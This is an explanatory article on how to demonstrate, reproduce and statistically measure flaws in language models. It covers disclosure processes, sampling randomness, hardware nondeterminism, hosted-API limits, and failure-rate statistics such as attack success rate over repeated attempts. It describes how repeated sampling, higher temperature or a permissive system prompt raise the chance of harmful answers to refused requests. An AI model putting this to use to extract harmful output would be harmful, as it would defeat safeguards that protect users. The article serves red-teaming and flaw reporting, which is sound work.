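# Proving and reproducing flaws in AI models whose outputs vary and whose hosted versions change

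## What a proof of concept does in software, and why language models complicate it

In computer security, a proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that triggers a fault, such as a short program, a specially made file or a list of steps. A researcher who finds a fault normally sends a proof of concept to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and makers. People now send similar reports about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for example when a model gives dangerous advice or reveals private data. These faults are harder to prove than software bugs because the model may misbehave on only some attempts, and its provider may have changed it by the time anyone repeats the test.

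### One bug, four jobs

Suppose version 2.3 of a photo viewer reads each picture's width from the file and divides by it to set the zoom. If the file gives the width as zero, the program divides by zero and crashes. The person who finds the flaw makes a tiny picture file with its width set to zero and attaches it to the bug report.

A proof of concept first serves to show that the bug exists. Without it, the developer has only the finder's word. *Report Validation*, part of a guide by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a vulnerability report "basically an assertion" and says that replicating its main claims is an important step in handling it. Confirmation by the vendor or an independent analyst is enough to make a report credible. Without either, the analyst weighs signs for and against the report's credibility. Proof-of-concept code or steps to reproduce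 the bug count in its favour, while a bare link to a video counts against it.

The second job is to let the recipient repeat the failure. The developer installs version 2.3, opens the picture and watches the program crash. This works only if both people have the same program, so CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* lists the exact version first.

The picture also helps the developer find the cause. A debugger, a tool that stops a program at the point of failure, can show the line with the division. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* warns that a report often shows one path to a bug when other paths reach the same code. The viewer's thumbnail maker might use the same division, and a developer who looked only at the zoom would miss that path.

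The fourth job is to test the fix. The developer adds a check for zero, builds version 2.4 and opens the picture again. If the program shows an error message instead of crashing, the fix works on the reported path, but somebody still has to test the thumbnails.

### Software proofs that usually fail

The photo viewer crashes every time, but many software proofs of concept work only some of the time. A race condition is a bug that appears only when two events happen in a particular order, sometimes within a tiny fraction of a second, so most attempts to trigger it fail. Other exploits depend on where a program's data sits in memory, and modern operating systems randomize that layout to make such attacks harder.

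*regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory by the security company Qualys on the vulnerability CVE-2024-6387, describes a case with both features. The bug was in OpenSSH, a program that many administrators use to log in to remote machines. When someone connects but does not log in within a time limit (120 seconds by default), an alarm interrupts the server. The code that handled the alarm called functions that are unsafe to use at that moment, because the interrupted work may have left the program's memory half rearranged. If the interruption came at the right instant, an attacker could take full control of the machine without a password.

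Hitting that instant took Qualys about 10,000 tries on average. Its most recent target, a 32-bit edition of Debian 12.5 (then the current stable release), ran a server that accepted 100 connections every 120 seconds. The advisory estimates that 10,000 tries at that pace take three to four hours. The attack also needed the memory address of a system library, which the researchers could guess correctly only half the time, so the average doubled to between six and eight hours.

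The time needed depended heavily on the set-up. On two much older systems, the researchers again needed about 10,000 tries. This took one to two days on one system and about a week on the other, the oldest, which accepted only 10 connections every ten minutes. The success rate also depended on the attackers' skill. The researchers' first success on the oldest system took about a month, and they had to improve their timing to bring the average down to a week. They ran all these attacks on virtual machines over a mostly stable network link, and a version for 64-bit systems was unfinished when Qualys contacted OpenSSH's developers on 19 May 2024. A developer who gave up after a thousand tries would most likely have seen every attempt fail. The developers had a fix in the code by 6 June.

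### What makes a rare success convincing

So a proof of concept can fail 9,999 times in 10,000 and still be good. This one was good because of the other evidence the researchers could show.

Qualys could name the vulnerable versions of OpenSSH, which are some very old releases and those from 8.5p1 up to, but not including, 9.8p1. Anyone who installs the package that Qualys attacked, even years later, has the same program.

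Qualys could also read the code, which let it trace the bug to an October 2020 change that accidentally removed a safeguard. That safeguard had been added after Mark Dowd reported the same bug in 2006. From the code alone, Qualys concluded that the bug was not exploitable on Ubuntu 24.04, because of an unrelated quirk in how that system starts the server.

The cause of the flaw also explained how often the attack succeeded. Most tries miss because the program is vulnerable only for an instant, and half of the tries that hit that instant fail because the attacker has to guess the library's address and is right only half the time. Knowing the cause matters most for judging the fix. The developers moved the unsafe code out of the alarm's path, which removed the vulnerable instant, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the change. Counting failed attacks would have been weaker evidence.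 If the fix had done nothing, and each try still had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 tries in a row would still fail more than a third of the time.

### What goes missing with a language model

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so users cannot inspect it or keep a copy. Programs send prompts to a hosted model and receive its answers through an API (application programming interface).

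Because a model usually picks each token partly by chance, the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. This randomness alone is no worse a problem than it was for the OpenSSH proof, but the other things that supported that proof tend to be missing for language models.

CERT/CC's *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* asks for "the exact software version or model version affected", but the user of a hosted model may have no way to know it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that versions are not apparent to end users of most consumer models, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the provider fixes it. A finder cannot install last month's version of a chatbot. Ordinary web services, which rarely have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, present the same difficulty, but continuous retraining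 makes it worse for models.

Inspection also helps less. Some developers let anyone download their models, and a downloaded copy doesn't change. But it consists of billions of numbers set by training, and usually has no equivalent of the line with the division. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a model's fault may mean retraining it, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. They also observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The photo viewer either crashes or keeps running, but a model may refuse a request and still give half of the dangerous instructions.

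If a model gives a forbidden answer in 3 runs out of 100 and the cause is unknown, nobody can explain the 3 by a time window or a coin toss, or read a patch and see that the number must now be zero. Counting runs, a poor substitute in the OpenSSH case, then becomes the main evidence.

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles word for word. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) called those examples hard to replicate in an earlier version of their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*. As outsiders, they could not tell whether the newspaper had selected its examples or the model had memorised articles systematically, because the copied text would look the same either way. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many attempts each example took, on a known version of the model.

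### Flaws and vulnerabilities

People need to agree on what a failure is before they count failures, and the established term, "vulnerability", is too narrow to cover everything people report about models. The CVE Program runs the catalogue from which CVE-2024-6387 takes its number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This second part, which is absent from the definition that Cattell and colleagues quoted in 2024, brings the term somewhat closer to what people report about models.

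Under the same rules, though, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. A chatbot that gives bad mental health advice does not have a vulnerability for that reason alone, however often it gives such advice. Under another rule, a way round an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is normally not a vulnerability. A provider could plausibly apply that rule to a filter that stops most harmful requests but lets a few through.

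Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the word "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is what the developer says the system is for, and scope is where its intended operation ends, including known limitations. Developers would state both in an extended model card, a document published alongside the model. The same behaviour can then be a flaw in one system but not in another. For example, a gory picture is a flaw in a system whose card promises pictures that are safe for children. Successfully manipulating a language model is out of scope if its card says that it comes with no protections.

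Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, use "flaw" more broadly. Their article announces a paper with 34 authors, and they want developers to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. The harms they mention include bad mental health advice and intimate images made without consent. In their scheme, a report names the policies that the flaw violates, so the model need not be judged against its developer's own description of it. Together, the two proposals suggest a workable definition of a flaw as model behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or intended use, whether or not an attacker is involved. The definition has to be broader than "vulnerability" because much of the harm that models do involves no break-in, as when a user asks an ordinary question and gets a harmful answer.

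Wider definitions create a difficulty that OpenSSH's developers never had, because everybody expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. They also imagine a card for a malware detector that lists a false alarm rate of 0.001 for large customers. One false alarm is consistent with that figure, so a report would have to show that the actual rate is higher.

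At the other extreme, one output can be enough. In the earlier version, Cattell and colleagues give the example of Google's image classifier labelling a Black person as a gorilla, an error they say should be reported publicly even if it happens once. They concede that deciding where a case falls between these extremes requires case-by-case judgement.

Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, is mostly a process for making that judgement. A reporter submits one or more sample inputs, each with an output that the model should not have given. The vendor checks whether the samples support the report, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. It may reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the reporter picked unrepresentative samples. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at data that the vendor considers too sensitive to show the reporter.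 If the report is accepted, the system would keep the evidence and rerun it periodically, since an old flaw can return in a later model, much as the 2006 bug returned in OpenSSH 8.5p1.

The panel seems the most useful part of the proposal. A reporter with 20 bad outputs may have hidden 2,000 good ones, and a vendor that calls the 20 a fluke may be relying on figures that no outsider can check. A neutral panel that can see both sets of evidence could settle the dispute. The reliance on the model card is weaker, because the vendor writes the card and a sparse one leaves little to violate. Under the proposal, the card's scope section would also exclude known problems that the vendor has no intention or ability to resolve within a year. Another clause would bring common uses of a general-purpose model into scope even if the card omits them, but the threshold for "common" is left open. In 2024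 all of this was still a plan, and the pilot had yet to take place.

Neither scheme removes the need for evidence, and Longpre and Appel recommend that a report about a model's outputs include how often the undesirable ones appear for relevant prompts. For the photo viewer, one small file and a version number were enough evidence. A report on a language model has to establish three things separately. It must show that an identified system produced the output, which a screenshot of a chat window does not do. It must show how often this happens, giving the number of runs as well as the number of failures. It must also give the exact prompt, the settings, and any documents or tools available to the model.

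## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Much of the variation people see when they try to reproduce a failure comes from the random choice of tokens. The rest comes from rounding in the provider's computers and from other text the model receives with the prompt.

### From scores to tokens

Before each token, the model takes in all the text so far, which means the prompt and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token it knows. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

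pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this for the next token.

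Suppose a user asks for something the model ought to refuse, and the first token will almost certainly be either "Sorry", which would begin a refusal, or "Sure", which would begin a harmful answer. If the score for "Sorry" is 4 points higher, the probability of "Sure" at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)). At temperature 1, this is 1.8%, or about one run in 56. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature turns the 4-point gap into 8 points, and the probability falls to 0.03%, or about one run in 3,000. At 1.5, it is 6.5%, or about one run in 15. A finder who tests the model at 1.5 would therefore get a failure rate almost 200 times as high as a developer who repeats the test on the same model at 0.5.

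The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. Engineers call this greedy decoding. In the example, it gives "Sorry" on every run, so a tester who used only temperature 0 would miss a failure that users at temperature 1 still encounter.

Many services also offer a setting called top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, a top-p of 0.1 limits the draw to the tokens in the top 10% of the probability. In the example, a top-p of 0.95 removes "Sure" at temperature 1, because "Sorry" alone accounts for 98.2%. At temperature 1.5, "Sorry" accounts for only 93.5%, so "Sure" stays in and comes up 6.5% of the time. (This assumes that the software applies the temperature before top-p, as is common.) A million runs without a failure at temperature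 1 would therefore not rule out failures at a slightly different setting.

The first token matters so much because the model generates each token from all the text so far, including its own output. After "Sure", the model is most likely to continue with tokens that usually follow it, and each of those makes a later refusal less likely. A token with a 1.8% chance of being drawn can therefore determine the course of the next several hundred, though a model may also open with "Sure" and then decline. In reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, almost any token of that reasoning may determine whether the model complies.

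Some APIs return the probabilities as logarithms. In one example on OpenAI's reference page, a model replying to "Hello!" gave "Hello" a 73% chance of being its first token and "Hi" a 27% chance, so their logarithms differ by about 1. With such figures, a tester could spot a 1.8% chance of a harmful opening without making hundreds of runs. But the figures cover only one token position in one text, while the failure rate is the combined probability of every sequence of tokens that ends in a harmful answer, so in practice testers have to run the prompt repeatedly and count the failures.

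A computer generates random numbers with a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two people who run the same model with the same seed, settings and text should therefore get the same answer. Someone who finds a rare failure in a downloaded model can save the seed so that others can replay the run. The replay works only if the model's probabilities also match, and small differences in how two computers do the arithmetic can change them.

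### Refusals that flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses a request. It tested four downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests had no added text meant to get past the model's training. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

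Over 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18.4% of requests on Gemma 3 12B, the steadiest model, and for 27.7% on Qwen 3 8B, the least steady. Many of these changes involved partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So about one request in nine got full compliance on some runs and a partial answer or refusal on others, and a single run could have shown either result.

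The flips were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of 112 requests that involved copyright, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. He sorted the requests by keyword, so the groups are rough, but the pattern fits how softmax turns scores into probabilities. A model with a clear rule about a subject presumably has a wide gap between its scores for refusing and complying, so the random draw rarely picks the lower-scoring option.

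Higher temperatures made the labels less stable, as expected. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. Yet the share of answers that fully complied was lowest at this temperature, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at temperature 1 are sometimes too incoherent to count as help. Another possible reason is that a higher temperature makes less likely tokens more probable, so a model that usually complies with a request will refuse it more often. A reporter therefore can't assume that raising the temperature will make a flaw easier to show.

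At temperature 0, the seed should make no difference because the software draws nothing at random, yet between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests got more than one label. The judge caused some of this variation, because it ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Larsen found this for 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers. But those 154 were only 17.6% of the total, and the model wrote at least two different texts for each of the other requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of requests.

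These results all come from small models and plain requests, and Larsen leaves open whether larger or closed models behave the same way. Sampling doesn't explain why the texts differ at temperature 0, but engineers have found an explanation that also applies to large hosted models.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers keep only a fixed number of digits of most numbers and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1,000, round 1,004 to 1,000, add another 4 and get 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,008 would round to 1,010. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format hardly more precise than this machine. Models compute every score from an enormous number of such sums.

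Rounding errors are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case. Two runs of a model on the same question produced the same text up to a certain point. For the next token, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the answers differed from there. Rounding should therefore matter most for borderline requests, or when a near-tie earlier in the text changes what the model writes next.

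According to Horace He, the operations that produce a model's answer normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which core of the graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. His September 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rejects the common explanation that the order changes between runs because the GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish unpredictably. The sentence it quotes as an example of this mistake matches one in Yuan and colleagues' paper word for word. The article includes a simple test in which a GPU repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same bits each time.

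He traces the variation to the number of requests the server handles at once. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can do all the adding for one part of the work. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, adds them on separate cores and combines the results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Traffic on the server can therefore change a user's answer, although no text passes between users. If exactly the same requests arrived together again, the server would give the same answers, but no user can arrange that.

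Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Later near-ties between tokens produced the other variants.

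The company's remedy is to rewrite the programs that do the adding so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" programs, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generating text takes longer. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, still about 60% longer than the standard software. Developers have since built the method into SGLang, a program for running models on servers, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

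Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or a little under three problems. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,200 tokens. For a similar-sized model that answers without long working, the standard deviations were only 1.7 points and about 210 tokens, since short answers contain fewer near-ties.

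The two groups disagree about what reorders the sums, but their measurements don't conflict. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware, and either change can reorder the sums without any race between cores. They propose computing in FP32, a 32-bit format, to make the rounding errors smaller. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. FP32 takes twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32, which uses about a third less memory than FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

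Neither remedy guarantees the same output on every machine. Batch-invariant software can still give a different result on another type of GPU or after a software update, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions among the hidden causes of variation. Someone who downloads a model and records the hardware, software versions, number format and seed can repeat a run almost as reliably as the photo viewer's crash. A user of a hosted model can't, because only the provider can install either remedy.

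An exact replay proves that the failure can happen, but most reports also need to show how many users are likely to encounter it, which one repeated run can't do. Yuan and colleagues advise researchers who have the resources to sample at a temperature above 0, make many runs and report the average with error bars. This advice also suits flaw reports, and the error bars can be calculated with ordinary statistics.

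### What the model reads besides the prompt

Besides the draw and the rounding, the text the model reads can change. The scores depend on all of that text, and the user's message may be a small part of it. Most apps begin with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the app's developer that users normally don't see. OpenAI calls its version a developer message and describes it as instructions to follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". The app may add earlier messages from the chat, notes about the user from past chats, the date, the user's location, web pages it has retrieved and descriptions of the tools the model can use.

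Such additions can matter more than the temperature. Suppose an app's system prompt tells the model that all users are doctors, and this raises the score of "Sure" by 2 points. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, and at temperature 1 the failure rate rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. Doubling the temperature would have had the same effect. A developer who tests the prompt without that system prompt would see the lower rate and might conclude that the reporter exaggerated.

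Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of context that stays the same in every run. Someone who makes 1,000 runs from an account with stored notes about their job will get a precise failure rate for that account, but it may not apply to anyone else's. Larsen avoided part of this problem by using no system prompt. This makes his test easy to repeat, but his failure rates may not match those in an app that uses one.

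Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by editing files or browsing the web, and they read much more than a chatbot does. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the series, can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, where programmers leave guidance for coding agents. Unclear or conflicting guidance may make the model stop early. The same prompt could therefore lead to a harmful action in one project folder and an early stop in another, and a report that left out the files would not explain why.

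An agent can also change the conditions of its own test. If it deletes the wrong file on the first run, it can't repeat the mistake on the second because the file is gone. Each run has to start from a fresh copy of the files, accounts and databases the agent can access. Live websites are harder to reset. Timing can matter too. OpenAI's GPT-6 models can keep working while a slow tool runs, so the tool's result may arrive at a different point in each run.

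### Which settings users can still choose

Fixing the temperature used to be the obvious way to make a test on a hosted model more repeatable, but OpenAI and Anthropic no longer allow users to set it on several of their recent models.

OpenAI's API reference still lists a seed and a temperature between 0 and 2. However, it marks the seed as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages its use and may remove it. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and says it does not guarantee determinism.

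Developers can set the temperature of OpenAI's models only at some levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much working a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the returned probabilities from their requests unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so nobody outside the company can set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", but Terra's default effort is medium, so a tester who switches reasoning off to control the temperature is no longer testing the model as it normally runs.

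Leaving the reasoning effort out of a request doesn't keep it constant either, because the default varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as "none", so the same request runs without reasoning on GPT-5.4 but with medium effort on GPT-6.1 Terra.

Anthropic withdrew its sampling controls in stages. When it launched Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it told developers in its *Release Notes* to set temperature or top-p, but not both. A developer's guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if either is set to a value other than the default. The guide also reports Anthropic as saying that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, which agrees with what Thinking Machines Lab found on its own servers.

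The same request may not produce an error when it goes through another company, such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through a single API. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says the company will ignore temperature and top-p for Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* has the same rule for Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who sends temperature 0 through OpenRouter may get a normal answer and no warning, and could then honestly report "temperature 0" for runs that all used the default.

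A flaw report can still give a useful failure rate without these controls. If nobody can change a model's temperature, everyone gets the provider's setting, so runs at that setting measure the failure rate that users actually face, even though the setting is unknown. The cause is harder to find, because a tester can no longer lower the temperature to see whether a failure depends on the model sampling an unlikely token.

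### What a reporter can fix, record or not see

The number of these conditions a reporter controls depends mainly on how they access the model. In the table, "fix" means the reporter can hold the condition constant and tell others how to do the same. "Record" means they can only note what it was, and "hidden" means they normally can't find out.

| Condition | Chat app | API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
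| Wording of the prompt | Fix | Fix | Fix |
| Earlier messages | Fix, by starting a new chat | Fix | Fix |
| System prompt | Hidden | Fix, apart from anything the provider adds | Fix |
| Stored notes about the user | Fix if the app can switch them off, otherwise record | Fix | Fix |
| Web pages and documents | Fix if the reporter supplies them, otherwise record | Fix if the reporter supplies them, otherwise record | Fix if the reporter supplies them, otherwise record |
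| Date and time | Record | Record | Fix |
| Tools | Record | Fix | Fix |
| Files and accounts open to an agent | Record | Fix, with a fresh copy for each run | Fix, with a fresh copy for each run |
| Reasoning effort | Record, if the app shows it | Fix | Fix |
| Temperature and top-p | Hidden | Fix on some models, hidden on others | Fix |
| Seed | Hidden | Best effort on some models | Fix |
| Batch size | Hidden | Hidden | Fix |
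| Hardware, software and number format | Hidden | Hidden | Fix or record |

The table leaves out the model version, because a provider can change what sits behind a name, and a user can't always tell.

An API gives much better evidence than a chat app, mainly because the reporter writes the system prompt and can send the recipient the entire request. But a flaw found in an app may not appear through the API, where the app's system prompt, notes and tools are missing. If it doesn't appear there, the reporter should say so, because the flaw may depend on something the app adds.

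The full response is worth saving too. OpenAI includes the reason the model stopped writing, such as a content filter removing part of the answer. A reporter who keeps only the visible text might mistake such a run for a refusal by the model. The response can also include the service tier, the class of processing the request received, which may differ from the one the user asked for.

Reporters can partly account for conditions they can't see by spreading their runs over several days and different hours, which gives those conditions a chance to vary. A hundred runs within one minute may all take place under similar server traffic, and if the provider is testing a change that day, it may affect all of them. Saving the time of each run also lets the provider check its logs for the conditions at that time.

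## Measuring how often a failure happens

To estimate a failure rate, a tester runs a prompt many times under the same conditions, counts the failures and divides by the number of runs. A second batch of runs would probably give a different count, so the result needs a margin of error. The tester can calculate one with the statistics used for coin tosses and opinion polls, provided that the runs are repeats of the same test.

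### From a count to a range

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 3 runs out of 20, an observed rate of 15%. If every run has the same probability p of failing, and no run affects another, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x failures in n runs is

P(x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence of results with x failures, and the fraction gives the number of such sequences. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would produce exactly 3 failures in 20 runs 19% of the time, and a model with a rate of 25% would do so 13% of the time. Observing 3 failures is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two rates.

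A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The tester calculates it from the runs, using a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of runs. For 3 failures in 20 runs, this gives a range from −0.6% to 30.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures in 20 runs, the range has zero width, which wrongly implies that the runs proved the model never fails.

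The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), a study of how chance affects tests of attacks on language models, uses this method because it still works when the rate is close to 0 or 100%.

For 3 failures in 20 runs, the Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. Its ends are the true rates at which a count of 3 would be 1.96 standard deviations from the expected count. For example, if the true rate were 36%, a tester would expect 7.2 failures in 20 runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.15, so 3 failures would be about as few as chance normally produces.

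More runs narrow the range, but halving its width takes about four times as many. With 15 failures in 100 runs the range is 9% to 23%, and with 150 in 1,000 it is 13% to 17%. A report that gives only "15%" could come from any of these tests, so a developer who then sees 1 failure in 20 runs can't tell whether the reporter exaggerated. If the reporter's figure also came from 20 runs, the two results are compatible.

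### When no run fails

A hundred runs without a failure don't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a tester can set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the answer is roughly

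p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 100 runs leave room for a rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 leave room for 0.3%. (The Wilson interval for 0 in 100 goes up to 3.7%, mainly because it allows for error in both directions and the rule of three allows for it in only one.)

The same formula shows how easily a short test misses a rare flaw.

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 runs all pass | Chance that 100 runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
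|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 29,956 |

A flaw that appears in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 100 runs. A developer who tries the reported prompt only 20 times will see 20 refusals about four times out of five, and may wrongly close the report as "not reproducible". Low failure rates can still matter. If people ask a chatbot a certain kind of question 100,000 times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100 bad answers a day.

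### One prompt or many

The binomial formula works well when a tester sends one prompt repeatedly with the same settings. But testers often want the rate for a whole subject, such as requests for help with fraud, so they try many prompts. Prompts differ a great deal, as the copyright and self-harm requests did in Larsen's experiments with refusals.

Suppose half the prompts on some subject never produce a failure and the other half produce one 20% of the time, so the average rate is 10%. A tester who picks 100 prompts at random and runs each one once gets an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the tester picks 10 prompts and runs each 10 times, the standard error rises to 4.2 points. With 2 prompts and 50 runs of each, it is 7.6 points. All three tests use 100 runs, so the binomial formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for each. That figure is too low for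 the second and third tests because the tester may happen to pick mostly vulnerable prompts, or mostly safe ones, and running the same prompts more times can't correct this.

How a reporter should divide the runs among prompts therefore depends on the claim. To show that a particular prompt fails 15% of the time, the reporter should run that prompt as often as possible. To show that the model fails on 10% of requests about fraud, the reporter needs many different requests, chosen in a way that doesn't favour the ones that fail.

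### The chance of at least one failure

An ordinary user who asks a question once faces the failure rate itself. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again after each refusal, so for an attacker the more useful figure is the chance of at least one failure in k attempts. All k pass with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model fails 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one failure. Papers on attacks call the failure rate the attack success rate (ASR) and often write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as "ASR@k".

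The formula is correct for a single prompt, but it overestimates the share of prompts that fail at least once when p is an average over prompts with different failure rates. In the example above, the average rate is 10%. After ten attempts, none of the safe half will have failed, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the vulnerable half will have, which is about 45% of all the prompts. The formula gives 65%. After 50 attempts, the true figure is about 50%, and the formula gives 99.5%.

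Whenever failure rates vary between prompts, the average rate overstates how many prompts will fail at least once in k attempts. As a prompt's failure rate p rises, its chance of having no failures falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a few prompts with very low rates keep the average chance high. A tester can avoid this error by counting failures separately for each prompt, though this takes many more runs.

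In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) generated between one and five outputs for each prompt from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used four small models: distilgpt2, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Gemma model. Simple automatic rules labelled whether each output was a success for the attacker, and a prompt counted as a success if any of its outputs was. The success rate rose with the number of outputs, and most of the rise came by about the third. Luo and Gowda recommend three outputs per prompt as a good balance between computation and coverage.

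Three outputs are better than one, but the flattening of the curve is weak evidence about rare failures. The curve for "at least one failure" always flattens, because prompts with high failure rates tend to fail early, leaving only those that rarely or never fail. A prompt that fails in 2% of runs has a 94% chance of passing its first three. The counts in the study are also small. With three outputs per prompt, the Gemma model had 4 successes, or about 2%, which implies roughly 200 prompts and an interval from 0.8% to 5%. Luo and Gowda warn that estimates become unstable when failures are this rare.

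### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the result from a smaller test. They modeled how failure rates vary between prompts instead of averaging them.

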